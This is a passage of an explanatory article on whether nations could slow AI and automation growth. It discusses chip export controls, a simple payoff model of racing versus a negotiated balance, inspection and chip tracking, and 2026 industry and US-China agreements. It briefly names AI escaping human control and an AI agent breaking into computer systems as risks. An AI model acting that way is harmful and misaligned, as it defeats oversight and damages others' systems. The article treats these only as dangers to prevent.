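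The history of nuclear weapons also gives some reason to think restraint could last. Only nine countries have them, though many more could have built them, and South Africa dismantled its arsenal. Alliances, inspections and controls on nuclear material all helped. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. This precedent suggests that the great powers would be unlikely to give up automation entirely, but that they might agree to limits and persuade many other countries to hold back. Robots would be harder to limit than warheads because they also have peaceful uses, such as building homes and making medicines.

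### What could make restraint last

Advanced AI chips come from so few suppliers that a handful of governments could keep them from a country that went ahead while others held back. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rules are meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips in data centres there, but similar ones could slow a country that tried to automate against its suppliers' wishes.

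Such controls would have to be tight, because by Binder's figures 100,000 chips could run about 370,000 robots, which would do the work of 1.6 million full-time employees if they worked non-stop at a person's pace. China is developing its own chips, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks it is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export controls also can't restrain the countries that impose them.

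Fear could restrain those countries. No government benefits if AI escapes everyone's control. Shulman adds that rival blocs would probably dislike being helpless more than they would enjoy being dominant, which leaves room for a deal. Suppose a government values dominance at 1, helplessness at −3 and a negotiated balance at 0. A race with even odds is then worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1

and both sides should prefer the balance. A government should race only if it thinks its chance of winning is above three quarters, and the risk that nobody stays in control raises that threshold.

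Restraint may be hard to sustain because both sides might think they will win. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former White House national security official, says that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Fear can also speed up a race. Shulman points out that people who want their own country to slow down for safety will be frightened of a rival that doesn't.

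Countries would find it easier to agree to grow slowly than not to grow at all. If every country promised not to grow and one secretly doubled its output each year, its economy would be four times as large as the others after two years. If they had agreed to double every two years instead, the cheater's economy would be only twice as large, and everyone else would still be getting richer. Shulman thinks a significant slowdown is possible if the great powers can ease one another's fears that a rival will suddenly gain a military advantage.

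### What an agreement would have to monitor

Inspectors enforcing a limit on growth would have to measure how much each country was building, while under a ban they could treat any automated factory as a violation. Steelworks and power stations are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably detect fast physical growth. They would find it harder to tell what a data centre was doing, because the same chips can run a hospital's computer systems or train a more powerful AI.

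Shulman suggests tracking AI chips so that governments know where they are and can regulate their use if necessary. Countries could also station staff at one another's leading data centres to check how developers train their models and what rules the models follow. Each country would need enough expertise of its own to understand what it was inspecting.

Countries that hold back would also want a promised share of the gains. The Netherlands, for example, supplies ASML's lithography machines, but the leading models are American. Shulman argues that the Dutch should ask now for assurances, perhaps in a treaty, that the United States won't use a lead in AI to claim ocean and space resources that belong to no country.

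Tracking systems take years to set up, so they, like treaties, would have to be ready before fast growth began. An early agreement is also easier to reach because nobody yet knows who would win. In the example above, the deal collapses once one side thinks its chance of winning is above three quarters.

### Where the talks stand

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

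On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump.

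Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. These commitments may make AI systems safer, but they don't limit how fast companies develop them.

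Talks between the United States and China have been similarly narrow. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, thinks an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could trigger a warning. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. At the same summit Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

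On 30 November Amodei went further and called for legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists his suggestions, which include letting the government block the training or release of a model and making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a company would otherwise finish a new model every six months, and could do no useful work during the wait, each cycle would take a third to a half longer. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. No new laws had followed by early December.

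Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay shows that a leading company will slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, but it is far too short to test whether restraint would last.

All these proposals concern AI models rather than robots or factories. They could delay full automation but would not directly limit how fast an economy grew afterward.

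### Objections to a slowdown

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. If audits cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with $20 million would spend all of it. Exempting small models would solve this problem, but safety advocates worry about some small models too, because anyone who downloads a model may be able to remove its safeguards.

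Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a slowdown that both countries could verify, since neither would have to give up its position. The United States is using chip controls to protect its lead, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the latest restrictions. The controls could help enforce an agreement, but because of this dispute they may also make one harder to reach.
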